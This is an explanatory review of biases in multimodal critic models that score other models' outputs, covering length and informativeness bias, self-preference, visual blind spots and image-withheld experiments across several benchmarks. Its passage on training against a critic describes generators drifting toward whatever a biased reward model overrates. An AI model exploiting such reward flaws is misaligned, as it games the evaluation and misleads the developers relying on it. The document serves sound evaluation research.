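# Biases of critic models in multimodal evaluation: visual blind spots, verbosity, model preference and generator artifacts

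## Critic models and the meaning of bias

A critic model, or judge, is a trained model that scores, compares or criticises the output of another model, the generator. Developers use critics because human grading is slow and expensive, and because older automatic metrics need a reference answer, which makes them work badly on open-ended tasks with many acceptable answers. A multimodal critic evaluates output from tasks that involve images. The generator may have written about an image, as in a caption or an answer to a question, or made an image from a written prompt. Most critics of text about images are multimodal large language models, which accept images as well as text.

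### What a critic receives and returns

Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, write the basic case as a function:

f(Q, I, R) → y, where y is a whole number from 1 to S

Q is the query, I is the image, R is the response being judged, and y is the score. S is the top of the scale, which is 10 in their benchmark. This is pointwise scoring, in which the critic gives one score to one output. In pairwise comparison, the critic receives two responses to the same query and image and returns the better one, or a tie if its instructions allow ties. Some prompts add a reference answer. Many critics also explain their judgments, and the critic in *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks* (2026) returns a score, an error type and an explanation.

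*LLaVA-Critic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues) gives an example of both pairwise and pointwise critiques. The picture shows a small train in a park, and the question asks what specifics are visible. One answer says the train has six cars, and the other correctly says it has four red cars. The pairwise critique prefers the four-car answer, citing the count. The pointwise critique judges that answer alone and gives it 85 out of 100, partly because it says the train is travelling when it is stationary. The pairwise critique reasonably omits this mistake, since both answers make it. A pairwise verdict can therefore pick the better of two poor answers without indicating that both are poor. A pointwise score is meant to measure absolute quality, but it does so only if 85 means the same thing from one picture to the next, which the format does not guarantee.

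### What people use critics for

Benchmark scoring is the most familiar use of critic models. Organisers collect answers from many generators, run one critic over all of them, and rank the generators by average score or by comparisons won. Image generation researchers do much the same. *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, includes three learned preference scores among its evaluation metrics: PickScore, ImageReward and HPS v2.

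A critic can also choose among outputs before anyone sees them. In best-of-n sampling, the generator produces n answers to one query and the critic keeps the highest-scoring one. Xiong and colleagues tried this with n = 5. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same practice for generated images, and also describes how scorers are used to filter training datasets and screen out harmful or low-quality pictures.

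The third use is to supply rewards for training, and a critic in that role is a reward model. Xiong and colleagues used theirs with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a generator on pairs of better and worse answers. For each question the generator wrote five answers. The critic then compared every ordered pair, 20 comparisons in all, and produced a relative score a(i, j) for answer j measured against answer i. The reward for answer i was

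r(i) = Σ a(k, i) − Σ a(i, l)

with each sum running over the other four answers. The answers with the highest and lowest rewards became the training pair. The use of both orders has a purpose: if the critic gives a constant advantage to whichever answer comes second, that advantage cancels in the subtraction. An advantage for whichever answer is longer would not cancel. It adds up across the two sums and reaches the generator as reward.

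A fault in a critic that would only misorder a leaderboard can do more damage in training, because training pushes the generator to produce more of whatever the critic overrates. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) discusses critic-supplied rewards alongside rewards learned from human preferences and rewards from deterministic checks, and describes the critic-supplied ones as "scalable but potentially biased".

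### Prompted models, fine-tuned critics and image scorers

The quickest way to get a critic is to prompt a general model. An evaluator gives GPT-4o or Gemini the image, the answers and grading instructions, and can change the criteria by editing the instructions. The drawbacks are price and dependence on a commercial model. Xiong and colleagues estimated that using GPT-4o as the reward model for three rounds of their training would have cost about $690.

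Developers make fine-tuned critics by taking a multimodal model that already handles ordinary visual tasks and training it further on examples of evaluation. Prometheus-Vision, an early one, scores answers against criteria that the user writes. LLaVA-Critic, which was trained mostly on judgements and reasons written by GPT models, handles both pointwise and pairwise prompts. Other developers replace the part of the model that produces words with a linear layer that returns a single number, which *BaseReward* (2025) describes as the usual construction for a reward model. Such a critic is convenient for training but gives no written reasons to inspect.

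Learned scoring functions for generated images are mostly smaller and more specialised. They take a prompt and an image and return one number. The table draws on descriptions from Abdel Magid and colleagues and from *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026).

| Scorer | Built on | Where the score comes from |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP, a model that matches images with text | How well image and prompt match, with no preference training |
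| VQAScore | A visual question-answering model | The probability of "Yes" when asked whether the figure shows the prompt's text |
| LAION Aesthetic | A linear predictor on top of CLIP | Aesthetic quality of the image alone; it ignores the prompt |
| PickScore | CLIP | About 500,000 pairwise choices by users of a public web application |
| ImageReward | BLIP, another image-text model | About 137,000 expert-annotated rankings |
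| HPS v2 | CLIP | Human rankings of images from ten generators, with image quality placed above fit to the prompt |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a multimodal language model | About 1 million human pairwise preferences |

PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv3 are Bradley–Terry models. If the scorer gives images A and B the scores s(A) and s(B), the model puts the probability that a person prefers A at 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A))). Because the formula uses only the difference between the scores, training on pairs of images for the same prompt determines how far apart their scores should be but not a common zero across prompts. Developers still deploy many such models as pointwise scorers, as *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) points out.

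### When a wrong verdict counts as bias

Suppose a critic picks the six-car answer. That is a wrong verdict, but it isn't yet evidence of bias.

The JCGM, the international committee that standardises measurement terms, divides measurement error into two components. Systematic error stays constant or varies predictably over repeated measurements, while random error varies unpredictably and is generally assumed to average zero. If a critic model picks the wrong answer on three runs out of ten, with no pattern to the three, a majority vote over repeated runs mostly fixes the problem. If it picks the wrong answer whenever that answer is the longer one, it will repeat the mistake on every run, and a majority vote will not correct it.

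Suppose a benchmark compares two equally good generators, using a critic whose pointwise scores carry random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. Over 1,000 pictures, the standard error of the difference between the generators' average scores is about 0.09. If the critic adds 0.3 points to one generator's answers because they are longer, that generator gains a false lead of more than three standard errors, which looks convincing. With 10,000 pictures the lead looks even more convincing, because the standard error shrinks while the bias stays at 0.3 points.

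A critic is biased when its verdicts change systematically with a feature that should not affect them, or systematically fail to change with one that should. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) formalises the first kind of bias for text. Ideally, a verdict depends only on how well each response does the task, but in practice it may also depend on irrelevant attributes, such as tone or length, and on stray cues in the context. Bias is a systematic change in the verdict when these attributes or cues vary and task quality stays fixed.

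A critic's sensitivity to relevant changes matters more when there is an image. Lee and colleagues ask that the score stay stable under changes that don't affect the response's quality, such as a mild visual transformation of the image, and that it fall when the image is blacked out or replaced with an unrelated one. Stability alone is not enough, because a critic that gave every answer a 7 would pass that test.

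Researchers disagree about whether a critic's lack of ability counts as bias. Zhou and colleagues use a separate term, judgement error, for a critic that misjudges quality because it lacks the knowledge or reasoning ability. On their definition, a critic that can't count train cars is incompetent rather than biased. That distinction helps when choosing a remedy, but it is hard to apply from the verdicts alone, and a consistent inability to count distorts a leaderboard just as a preference for long answers does. The wider definition, which includes both, therefore seems more useful for multimodal critics. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of bias that plainly isn't incapacity. A question asks for the name of a park, but the photograph doesn't show the name. When asked directly, the model correctly answers that the name cannot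 be determined, yet when acting as judge, it picks an answer that invents one.

Which features should change a verdict also depends on the task. The pointwise prompt in the train example calls for a correct and comprehensive description, so accurate extra detail deserves credit. Human preference is not a neutral standard either. The experiments in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) link the scores of several preference models to the attractiveness of the faces in the images. Such a model is biased as a measure of image quality, but it may predict votes quite well and is perhaps unbiased as a measure of what people click on.

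### Four ways to get the train wrong

A visual blind spot is a kind of visual evidence or error that a critic systematically fails to take into account. A critic with a blind spot for the number of objects would score the four-car and six-car answers alike. Verbosity bias, or length bias, is a preference for a longer answer when the extra length adds nothing of value, as when a critic prefers the six-car answer after a second mention of the potted plants makes it longer.

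Model preference bias means scoring the outputs of particular models higher or lower than their quality warrants. It is self-preference if the six-car answer wins because the critic's own model wrote it. Generator-specific artifacts are recurring features of one generator's outputs that a critic may treat as a sign of quality or fail to notice as a defect. If an image model drew the train, they might include saturated colour in every picture or wheels that merge into the track.

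Verbosity bias is closely related to two other biases. Zou and colleagues define informativeness bias as favouring the more informative answer over the correct one, as happens with the invented park name. It overlaps with length bias but differs from it, since a short answer can contain a very specific falsehood. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, use "plausibility capture" for a critic's tendency to accept an answer more readily when it comes with a coherent explanation. For example, adding a sensible-sounding account of how to count the cars could lead a critic to accept the answer "six cars" after rejecting it without the explanation.

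All of these can produce the same wrong verdict on the train, so researchers can't identify the cause from the verdict alone. They need study designs that separate the possible causes.

### What each kind of study can answer

Agreement studies measure how often a critic's verdicts match those of human judges, but they provide little evidence about why the critic reaches those verdicts. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o label the more informative answer in each pair from MLLM-as-a-Judge, a benchmark with human verdicts. People preferred the less informative answer in 32% of pairs. A rule that always chose the more informative answer, without access to the image, would therefore agree with people about 68% of the time.

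Withheld-input studies test for that weakness directly. The researcher removes the image, or replaces it with a black one, and checks whether the critic's verdicts change. If accuracy barely drops, the critic must be basing its verdicts on something in the text, but the design doesn't show what that is.

The best way to show that a particular feature affects a critic model's verdict is to change that feature and hold the rest fixed. Cai and colleagues vary only the explanation, keeping the image, the question and the candidate answer the same. Abdel Magid and colleagues score matched sets of pictures in which the people differ only in attributes such as race or gender. This method covers only the features someone thought to test, and it fails if the edit also changes the quality of the answer, so researchers need to check their edits.

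Measuring model preference requires a different comparison, because a critic may score its own model's captions highly just because they are good. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models each caption the same 4,500 images and then score all 54,000 captions. This design shows whether a judge rates a given generator higher than the other judges do, but it cannot detect a preference that all 12 judges share.

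In training experiments, researchers can investigate where a critic's bias comes from by changing the critic's training data and observing how its verdicts change. They can also study the bias under optimization pressure by training a generator against the critic and examining the generator's outputs. This second approach can expose faults that no one had listed in advance, because the generator drifts towards anything that earns reward.

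Tests of remedies measure whether an intervention reduces the bias without making the critic worse at its job. The intervention can change the judging procedure, for instance by having the critic correct the candidate answers against the image before comparing them, or it can adjust the critic's outputs afterwards. The JCGM vocabulary allows for correcting a known systematic error, but many critic biases probably aren't known yet, which makes them harder to correct. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) addresses this problem with a calibration method meant to cover groups of answers that nobody has specified beforehand.

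## How well critics agree with human judges

*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was an early large-scale study of agreement between critic models and human judges. It collected about 17,000 answers from six models to 4,414 image-instruction pairs. The pairs came from 14 datasets, which included photographs, charts, maths problems, web pages and AI-generated pictures. Six of the paper's authors judged the answers and were told to ignore length, position and the name of the model. Eleven multimodal models then judged the answers too.

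### The first results and the first biases

The critic models had three tasks: scoring one answer from 1 to 5, choosing the better of two with ties allowed, and ranking a batch of answers. OpenAI's GPT-4V did best on all three. It agreed with people on 63.6% of pairs, or 77.3% with ties left out. Its scores matched human scores only moderately, with a correlation that averaged 0.490, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship. Google's Gemini averaged 0.304. GPT-4V's correlation also varied widely by type of material and was 0.645 on charts but 0.185 on web pages.

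Gemini's correlation with human scores was low because its scores hardly separated good answers from bad ones. It gave most answers about 4 points and seldom gave 1 or 2. Its scores also varied between runs, so some of the disagreement with people was random error. Chen and colleagues ran each judgment six times and counted it as consistent if more than half of the runs agreed. By that test, 61.1% of GPT-4V's scores were consistent, against 5.4% of Gemini's. The gap was much smaller in pairwise comparison (67.5% against 54.7%).

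The open models LLaVA and CogVLM kept choosing the answer in the same position. When a ranking prompt contained the sequence "ABCD", LLaVA returned that sequence 88.2% of the time. GPT-4V slightly favored its own answers, while Gemini scored answers from all sources similarly. GPT-4V's preference is weak evidence of bias, because its answers may have been better.

The evidence on length is stronger. GPT-4V and Gemini both gave higher scores to longer answers, but this could be just because the longer answers contained more. To separate length from content, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 lengthen answers without seeing the images, while keeping their original meaning. GPT-4V's scores rose by an average of 0.6 points and Gemini's by 0.75, which are large increases on a five-point scale. However, GPT-4 may also have made some answers clearer, in which case those answers deserved part of the increase.

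As an attempted remedy, Chen and colleagues added reasoning steps about the image and the instruction before the verdict. The judges then invented fewer details but agreed less with people. On ten of the datasets, GPT-4V's correlation with human scores fell from 0.557 to 0.299, and its accuracy on pairs without ties fell from 80.6% to 72.8%. Chen and colleagues suggest that a mistake in an early step can spoil the final judgment.

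### Harder pairs and more careful labels

Later benchmarks focused on cases that are difficult for critics. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) has 1,250 examples covering visual perception, hallucination detection and reasoning. AI models helped annotate the examples, and people verified the labels. Of the 16 models tested, GPT-4o was right 65.4% of the time, and open models were often close to the 50% expected from guessing.

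The models tested in *VLRewardBench* (2025) failed mainly at basic visual perception rather than reasoning, according to the benchmark's project page. These failures are visual blind spots if they are systematic. The page also gives a correlation above 0.9 between benchmark scores and performance on downstream vision-language tasks. This is encouraging, but it may be partly because stronger models tend to do better at everything.

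Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) put more work into the labels for *Multimodal RewardBench*. Their benchmark has 5,211 items, each with a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. They hired expert annotators for general questions, mathematics and each of 30 academic subjects, but these experts judged only long written answers, which make up 2,421 items (46%). The labels for coding, safety and short visual questions came from existing datasets. A successor, *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, extends the approach to outputs that mix text and images.

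For the mathematics and academic questions, Yasunaga and colleagues had a single model write ten answers to each prompt, then picked one that reached the correct final answer and one that did not. Because the same model wrote both, a critic's preference for a particular generator could not affect its choice. The experts then read the reasoning behind the correct final answers, and the researchers removed about 40% of the remaining items because that reasoning was flawed, which checking only the final answers would have missed.

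Three annotators judged each pair of answers to the general questions. In pilot rounds, all three agreed on whether an answer was correct only 61% of the time, rising to 75% after Yasunaga and colleagues told them to focus on major errors and omissions. The researchers dropped pairs when the three annotators each gave a different verdict on which answer was better, or when the majority saw no real difference. The benchmark therefore leaves out many of the cases that people find hard to judge.

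The best judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were right only 72.0% of the time, followed by GPT-4o at 71.5%. All three scored 86% or 87% on short visual questions, but only about 63% when judging which of two long general answers was correct and about 60% when judging whether a meme was hateful. The overall figure therefore depends a good deal on the mix of tasks.

Overall accuracy can also hide a bias completely. One category has pictures of people with questions such as whether the person is rich or poor, and the right answer is that it's unclear. Llama 3.2 11B, a small open model, chose the right answer 20.9% of the time, while random choice would have scored about 50%. Its overall accuracy was 52.4%, close to chance, but on these questions it systematically chose unsupported answers over ones that admitted uncertainty, much like the critic in the previous section that chose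 an invented park name.

### Different winners on different criteria

A single overall preference is a crude label when one answer is more complete and the other more accurate. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) collected a separate label for each criterion. Nine doctoral students in computer science compared pairs of answers on one criterion at a time. For open-ended tasks, the criteria were completeness, visual grounding, factual accuracy, expressiveness and clarity. Reasoning tasks had a similar set, which included logic and conciseness.

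The benchmark has 425 prompts and 1,425 labels. The students agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.718 on open-ended tasks and 0.805 on reasoning tasks. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement.

Human verdicts conflicted across criteria for 206 of the 299 open-ended prompts and 109 of the 126 reasoning prompts. The researchers favoured conflicting cases when they chose what to keep, so these shares don't show how often such conflicts occur naturally. They also discarded pairs on which three strong judge models all agreed. Most of the remaining pairs have answers of similar length, so favouring long answers helps a critic less here than on an ordinary benchmark.

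OpenAI's o4-mini did best of the 25 judges. It was right on every criterion for 32.78% of open-ended prompts and 53.17% of reasoning prompts. The first figure is low partly because an open-ended prompt has about 3.3 criteria, and the judge must be right on all of them. The model was right on 69.67% of individual criteria, so if its errors were independent, it would be right on every criterion for about 30% of open-ended prompts (0.6967^3.3).

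On some open-ended prompts, people chose different winners on different criteria. In 64.56% of these cases, o4-mini also chose different winners for at least one pair of conflicting criteria. UnifiedReward-7B, a fine-tuned critic, did so in only 16.50%. In the rest, if people preferred answer A for completeness and answer B for accuracy, UnifiedReward-7B chose the same answer for both. It seems to apply one overall judgment to every criterion, so rewriting the criteria in its prompt would probably change little.

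UnifiedReward-7B scored lower than its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reached 36.14%. This suggests that fine-tuning made the problem worse. Xiong and colleagues blame training on overall preferences and a narrow range of critic prompts. But R1-Reward, another critic built on the same model, improved to 45.63%, so fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect.

Scoring each criterion separately also reveals differences between judges with similar averages. On open-ended tasks, GPT-4o averaged 69.57% and the newer GPT-5 averaged 68.51%, but GPT-5 was about ten points better at judging factual accuracy and nearly 18 points worse at judging expressiveness. This is a good reason to prefer GPT-5 for catching hallucinations, despite its lower average.

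### When another model supplies the labels

Human labels are expensive, and some researchers measure critics mainly against other models. *Judging the Judges* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, small enough for a company to run on private data. The models judged captions and answers about charts, and the study compared their judgments with about 100,000 from GPT-4o and LLaVA-Critic-70B.

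LLaVA-Critic-7B agreed best with these references, at 77% to 80% depending on the chart task. It also had the highest length bias of the models tested, scoring 76.4 on a measure of how closely a judge's wrong choices tracked answer length. Qwen2-VL-7B had the lowest, at 21.5. LLaVA-Critic-7B's agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the model is a smaller relative of one reference judge and much of its training data came from GPT models. If the references also favour long answers, a critic that shares this preference will agree with them more often.

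In another experiment, which did not depend on model labels, Laskar and colleagues wrote two answers for each of 400 charts. The answers had similar content, but only one followed detailed instructions about format, length and structure. LLaVA-Critic-7B picked the answer that followed the instructions 45.5% of the time. mPLUG-Owl3-7B, whose agreement with the reference judges was unremarkable, picked it 93.5% of the time.

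In a small human check on the references, two annotators rated 100 responses from 1 to 5. Their ratings differed from LLaVA-Critic-70B's by 0.81 points on average and from GPT-4o's by 0.93. Laskar and colleagues treat this as close agreement, but it seems rather loose for a five-point scale, especially since other multimodal judges have given most answers similar scores.

In *MM-CRITIC*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025) evaluated written critiques as well as verdicts. They collected 4,471 answers to more than 500 kinds of task. GPT-4o, with access to the correct or reference answers, labelled each answer right or wrong and wrote a reference critique. GPT-4.1 then graded the tested models' critiques, treating the reference as worth 8 out of 10. o4-mini judged correctness most accurately, at 90.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest critique score, 8.514.

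GPT-4.1 scored the critiques, so one critic was judging others, with the usual risks. Zeng and colleagues found that longer critiques tended to get higher scores. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 8.216 for its critiques and the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B only 6.911, though they were almost equally accurate at judging correctness (82.9% and 83.4%). Zeng and colleagues attribute the gap to length. The longer critiques may also have been more useful, but we can't tell from GPT-4.1's scores.

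To test for a preference specific to GPT models, Zeng and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's reference critiques with ones from Gemini 2.5 Flash and used Claude Sonnet 4 as a second grader. The ranking of five models barely changed. This test would not detect a bias toward long critiques if both graders, GPT-4.1 and Claude, shared it.

### What agreement leaves open

GPT-4o appears in most of these studies, and its results vary with the test.

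| Study | Size | Source of reference verdicts | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, *MLLM-as-a-Judge* | 4,414 image–instruction pairs | Six of the authors | Not tested as a judge with images; GPT-4V reached 77.3% on pairs without ties |
| *VL-RewardBench* | 1,250 examples | AI-assisted annotation, verified by people | 65.4% |
| Yasunaga and colleagues, *Multimodal RewardBench* | 5,211 answer pairs | Hired experts for 46%, existing datasets for the rest | 71.5% |
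| Xiong and colleagues, *Multi-Crit* | 425 prompts, 1,425 labels | Nine doctoral students | About 70% per criterion |
| Laskar and colleagues, *Judging the Judges* | About 100,000 reference judgments | GPT-4o and LLaVA-Critic-70B | None, as it supplied labels |
| Zeng and colleagues, *MM-CRITIC* | 4,471 answers | GPT-4o with the correct or reference answers | 83.0% at telling right from wrong |

GPT-4V's 77.3% and the 72% of the best judges on Multimodal RewardBench were measured on different pairs, so the drop doesn't show that critics got worse. The newest judges in these studies, such as GPT-5 and o3, date from 2025. Their scores are a poor guide to the strongest critics available in late 2026.

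Errors in the human labels also make agreement a less reliable measure of a critic's accuracy. Suppose the labels are wrong for 10% of pairs and a critic is wrong for 20%. If the two never err on the same pair, they agree on 70% of pairs. If their errors are independent, they agree on 74%. If the critic repeats every human error and adds some of its own, they agree on 90%. The critic is 80% accurate in all three cases, but its agreement with the labels is highest when it shares the annotators' biases.

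Annotators may accept a critic's verdict because they have read a plausible case for it. On ten of the datasets in MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4V reached the same verdict as people on 68.3% of pairs. When annotators reviewed GPT-4V's judgments and said whether they agreed, they accepted 79.3%. Some of the difference may also come from pairs that were close enough for either verdict to be reasonable.

A more basic problem is that a critic can reach the human verdict for a bad reason. In one pair from Multimodal RewardBench, the question is how many directions a car could take when the traffic light in a photograph turns green. The correct answer lists three directions and cites the arrow sign. The wrong answer is a single sentence that gives the number as two. A critic that can read the sign will choose correctly, but so will one that always chooses the longer answer. The annotators' instructions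 make such coincidences more likely because they sensibly count a major omission as a fault. A preference for the more informative answer can also produce agreement, as the figures from Zou and colleagues in the previous section suggest.

Chen and colleagues also ran GPT-4V on a sample of 425 pairs without the pictures or any description of them. With ties excluded, it agreed with people 86.8% of the time, higher than the 77.3% it reached on the full set with pictures. With ties included, its agreement was 49.1%, well below the 63.6% it reached with pictures. These comparisons are imperfect because the samples differ and GPT-4V returned a judgment for only 355 of the 425 pairs. Still, on many of the pairs where it chose a winner, GPT-4V evidently didn't need the image to match the judgments of people who had seen it.

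## Judgments made with the image withheld

The GPT-4V test without images covered only one judge and 425 pairs. Zou and colleagues made the same comparison with six judges on two of the benchmarks from the previous section, using 7,756 answer pairs from MLLM-as-a-Judge and 1,247 from VL-RewardBench. Each judge chose the better answer in every pair, first with the image and then with only the question and the two answers.

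### Accuracy with and without the image

Their image reliance score is the difference in accuracy between the two runs, where an accurate verdict is one that matches the human preference:

image reliance score = accuracy with the image − accuracy without it

A score of 0 means the judge matched people equally often with and without the image, and a negative score means it matched them more often without it.

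| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge: without image | With | Score | VL-RewardBench: without image | With | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.46% | 66.45% | 0.99 | 57.92% | 61.12% | 3.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.94% | 66.92% | 1.98 | 53.71% | 56.25% | 2.54 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 62.46% | 65.28% | 2.82 | 55.44% | 59.46% | 4.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 53.32% | 56.21% | 2.89 | 42.63% | 44.76% | 2.13 |
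| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.96% | 58.95% | −1.01 | 46.31% | 48.83% | 2.52 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.48% | 65.35% | −0.13 | 54.13% | 56.01% | 1.88 |

Adding the image raised judges' scores by under 3 points on MLLM-as-a-Judge and under 5 on VL-RewardBench. Some of these gains could be due to chance. If the image changed a fifth of a judge's verdicts, the standard error of its gain would be about 0.5 points on MLLM-as-a-Judge and 1.3 on VL-RewardBench, which is smaller. All six scores on VL-RewardBench rose, though, so the images probably help a little there.

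Two of the LLaVA models scored below 50% on VL-RewardBench even with the image. This is probably because the benchmark contains only pairs that several smaller models, including earlier LLaVA models, got wrong.

A low image reliance score is a problem here because the text clearly wasn't enough to identify the better answer. Even with the image, the best judges were wrong on about a third of the pairs, so there were many errors that the image could have helped correct.

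### A preference for the more informative answer

To find out what the judges were relying on instead, Zou and colleagues used GPT-4o's labels for the more informative answer in each pair. GPT-4o saw only the text, and its instructions were to consider helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail but not correctness. The pairs in which people preferred the less informative answer are misleading, because a judge that goes by detail will choose wrongly. Zou and colleagues then defined two biases:

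informativeness bias = accuracy when the more informative answer is right − accuracy when it is wrong

length bias = accuracy when the longer answer is right − accuracy when the shorter answer is right

Informativeness bias would be 100 points for a judge that always chose the more informative answer and 0 for one that always matched people. A judge that tossed a coin would also score 0, so a low bias is a good sign only if accuracy is high.

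These are the results on MLLM-as-a-Judge, with the image included:

| Judge | Accuracy when the more informative answer is right | Accuracy when it is wrong | Informativeness bias | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 | 32.9 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 | 26.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4% | 33.3% | 47.1 | 25.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 | 9.9 |
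| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6% | 39.1% | 29.5 | 19.3 |

The results on VL-RewardBench were similar, with an informativeness bias of 58.6 points for GPT-4o, 55.4 for Llama and 31.6 for Gemini. LLaVA-1.6-34B had a bias of about 60 points on both benchmarks.

GPT-4o's overall accuracy hides this fault, because misleading pairs make up only 32% of MLLM-as-a-Judge:

0.68 × 85.3 + 0.32 × 26.3 ≈ 66.4%

If half of the pairs were misleading, the same judge with the same habits would score much lower:

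0.50 × 85.3 + 0.50 × 26.3 = 55.8%

Zou and colleagues confirmed the drop by removing pairs until the two groups were equal in size. On this balanced set, the judges did only slightly better than random guessing. The researchers regard the balanced figure as a better reflection of real performance, but the 50% share of misleading pairs is arbitrary. A developer's own share may be higher if the generator often invents details, or far lower if it rarely does.

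Always choosing the more informative answer, without seeing the image, is right about 68% of the time. None of the eight judges that Zou and colleagues tested with the standard prompt beat this rule. The closest was Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 67.63%.

The table also shows that the judges' choices depended little on whether the more informative answer was right. GPT-4o chose that answer in 85.3% of pairs where it was right and in 73.7% (100 − 26.3) of pairs where it was wrong, a difference of 11.6 points. The difference was 19.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 points for Phi-4-multimodal. Phi-4-multimodal had the smallest informativeness bias of the five judges, but it seems less biased mainly because it was closer to guessing.

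### Faulty labels and harder pairs

These measures treat the human preferences as correct, so people have an informativeness bias of zero by definition. But annotators often disagree, as Yasunaga and colleagues found in their pilot rounds.

Zou and colleagues found many errors in the human labels and corrected them by hand before the analysis. One VL-RewardBench question was how many flags were visible along a street, and the human label favoured an answer of 27 over one that said there were too many to count. The photograph shows far more than 27 flags, so the researchers reversed the label. This correction seems right, but the more specific answer now loses. Researchers who already suspect judges of overrating detail may notice errors of this kind more easily than other errors, which would raise the measured bias.

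The remaining label errors can also inflate the measured bias. Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong at random and that 32% of pairs appear to be misleading. More than a fifth of those pairs would be ordinary ones with the wrong label. A flawless judge would then seem to be right on about 77% of those pairs and 96% of the others, an informativeness bias of about 19 points. Label errors could therefore account for part of the bias in the table, but surely not all of it, because nearly a quarter of the labels would have to be wrong for a flawless judge to show GPT-4o's 59 points.

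GPT-4o's labels for informativeness are another possible weak point. Zou and colleagues had people label 100 pairs from each benchmark, again from the text alone, and these labels matched GPT-4o's on 91% and 94% of the pairs. The agreement is good, but the sample is small. GPT-4o also had to pick a winner even when two answers were about equally informative. It was also instructed to give credit for relevance and conciseness, so its label may be closer to "seems better from the text alone" than "contains more detail".

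GPT-4o was also one of the judges, and its verdicts may agree with its own labels for reasons unrelated to detail. This probably isn't the main explanation, since Llama and LLaVA-1.6-34B had biases of similar size.

Standard judging prompts list depth and level of detail alongside accuracy, so a judge that rewards detail is partly following its instructions, though these don't include rewarding false detail.

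All five judges in the table scored below 40% on misleading pairs, and GPT-4o scored 26.3%. Difficulty alone doesn't explain these scores, because it would move accuracy towards 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Something was also biasing the judges towards the wrong answer. Misleading pairs may still be harder, since telling a short correct answer from a detailed one with a subtle visual mistake takes careful checking, and a judge could fail at this without any preference for detail. Difficulty could also make the bias worse, because a judge that can't settle a question from the image may rely on the text.

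### Separating detail from length

More informative answers are usually longer, so a judge that favored long answers would also appear to favor informative ones. In the table, informativeness bias is larger than length bias for every judge, but this isn't enough to separate the two biases, because the same verdicts contribute to both.

Zou and colleagues therefore matched the answers for length. They had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair by repeating its content or making it wordier, with instructions to add no new information. They then kept only pairs whose answers were within five words of each other.

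After the change, informativeness bias on MLLM-as-a-Judge fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o, from 52.9 to 40.2 for Llama, from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 60.2 to 36.7 for LLaVA-1.6-34B. On VL-RewardBench, the four judges had biases between 26.0 and 45.5 points after the change.

Length explains part of the preference, and quite a large part for LLaVA-1.6-34B, but a judge that ignored word count would probably still favour the more informative answer. This is decent evidence that the two biases are distinct. Zou and colleagues call informativeness bias the root cause of length bias, but the experiment doesn't show this, because it only measures the preference that remains after differences in length are removed. A judge could have both biases independently.

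The padding may also have distorted the measurement of the remaining bias. The shorter answer is usually the less informative one, so on misleading pairs the padded answer is usually the correct one. If repetition makes judges less likely to choose an answer, they will reject more of these correct answers, and the remaining bias will look larger than it is. It could instead look smaller than it is if GPT-4o added new detail despite its instructions. Testing judges on unedited pairs in which the more informative answer is shorter would help check for these effects.

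### Questions the judge can answer itself

Zou and colleagues argue that the judges could often identify the right answer but chose the wrong one, as with the invented park name. In another example, the question is what is written at the top of the left page of an open book. GPT-4o reads the title correctly when asked directly. As a judge, it locates the title on the right page and chooses a long answer that gives a photo caption instead.

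They support this claim with examples rather than a count, and one of their experiments suggests it may not hold for most misleading pairs. In that experiment, GPT-4o answered the question itself, then used its answer as a reference when judging. If it could usually answer correctly, its accuracy on misleading pairs should have risen a lot, but it rose only from 26.3% to 31.8%. Its accuracy on the other pairs fell from 85.3% to 80.7%, partly because it rejected true details that its own answer had left out. The weak result could mean that GPT-4o's answers were often wrong, or that it didn't use them well. Zou and colleagues had more success with BIRCH, a method in which the judge corrects the candidate answers before comparing them.

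In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how often two small open models misjudged answers despite answering the visual question correctly themselves. They took questions from MLLM-as-a-Judge, paired correct answers with versions that kept the same reasoning but contained a false visual detail, and also asked each judge the visual question directly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose wrongly in 30.5% of comparisons. In 14.0% of all comparisons it chose wrongly and also got the direct question wrong, while in 16.4% it answered the direct question correctly but still failed to prefer the correct answer. For Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a fine-tuned critic, these last two figures were 9.4% and 14.1%.

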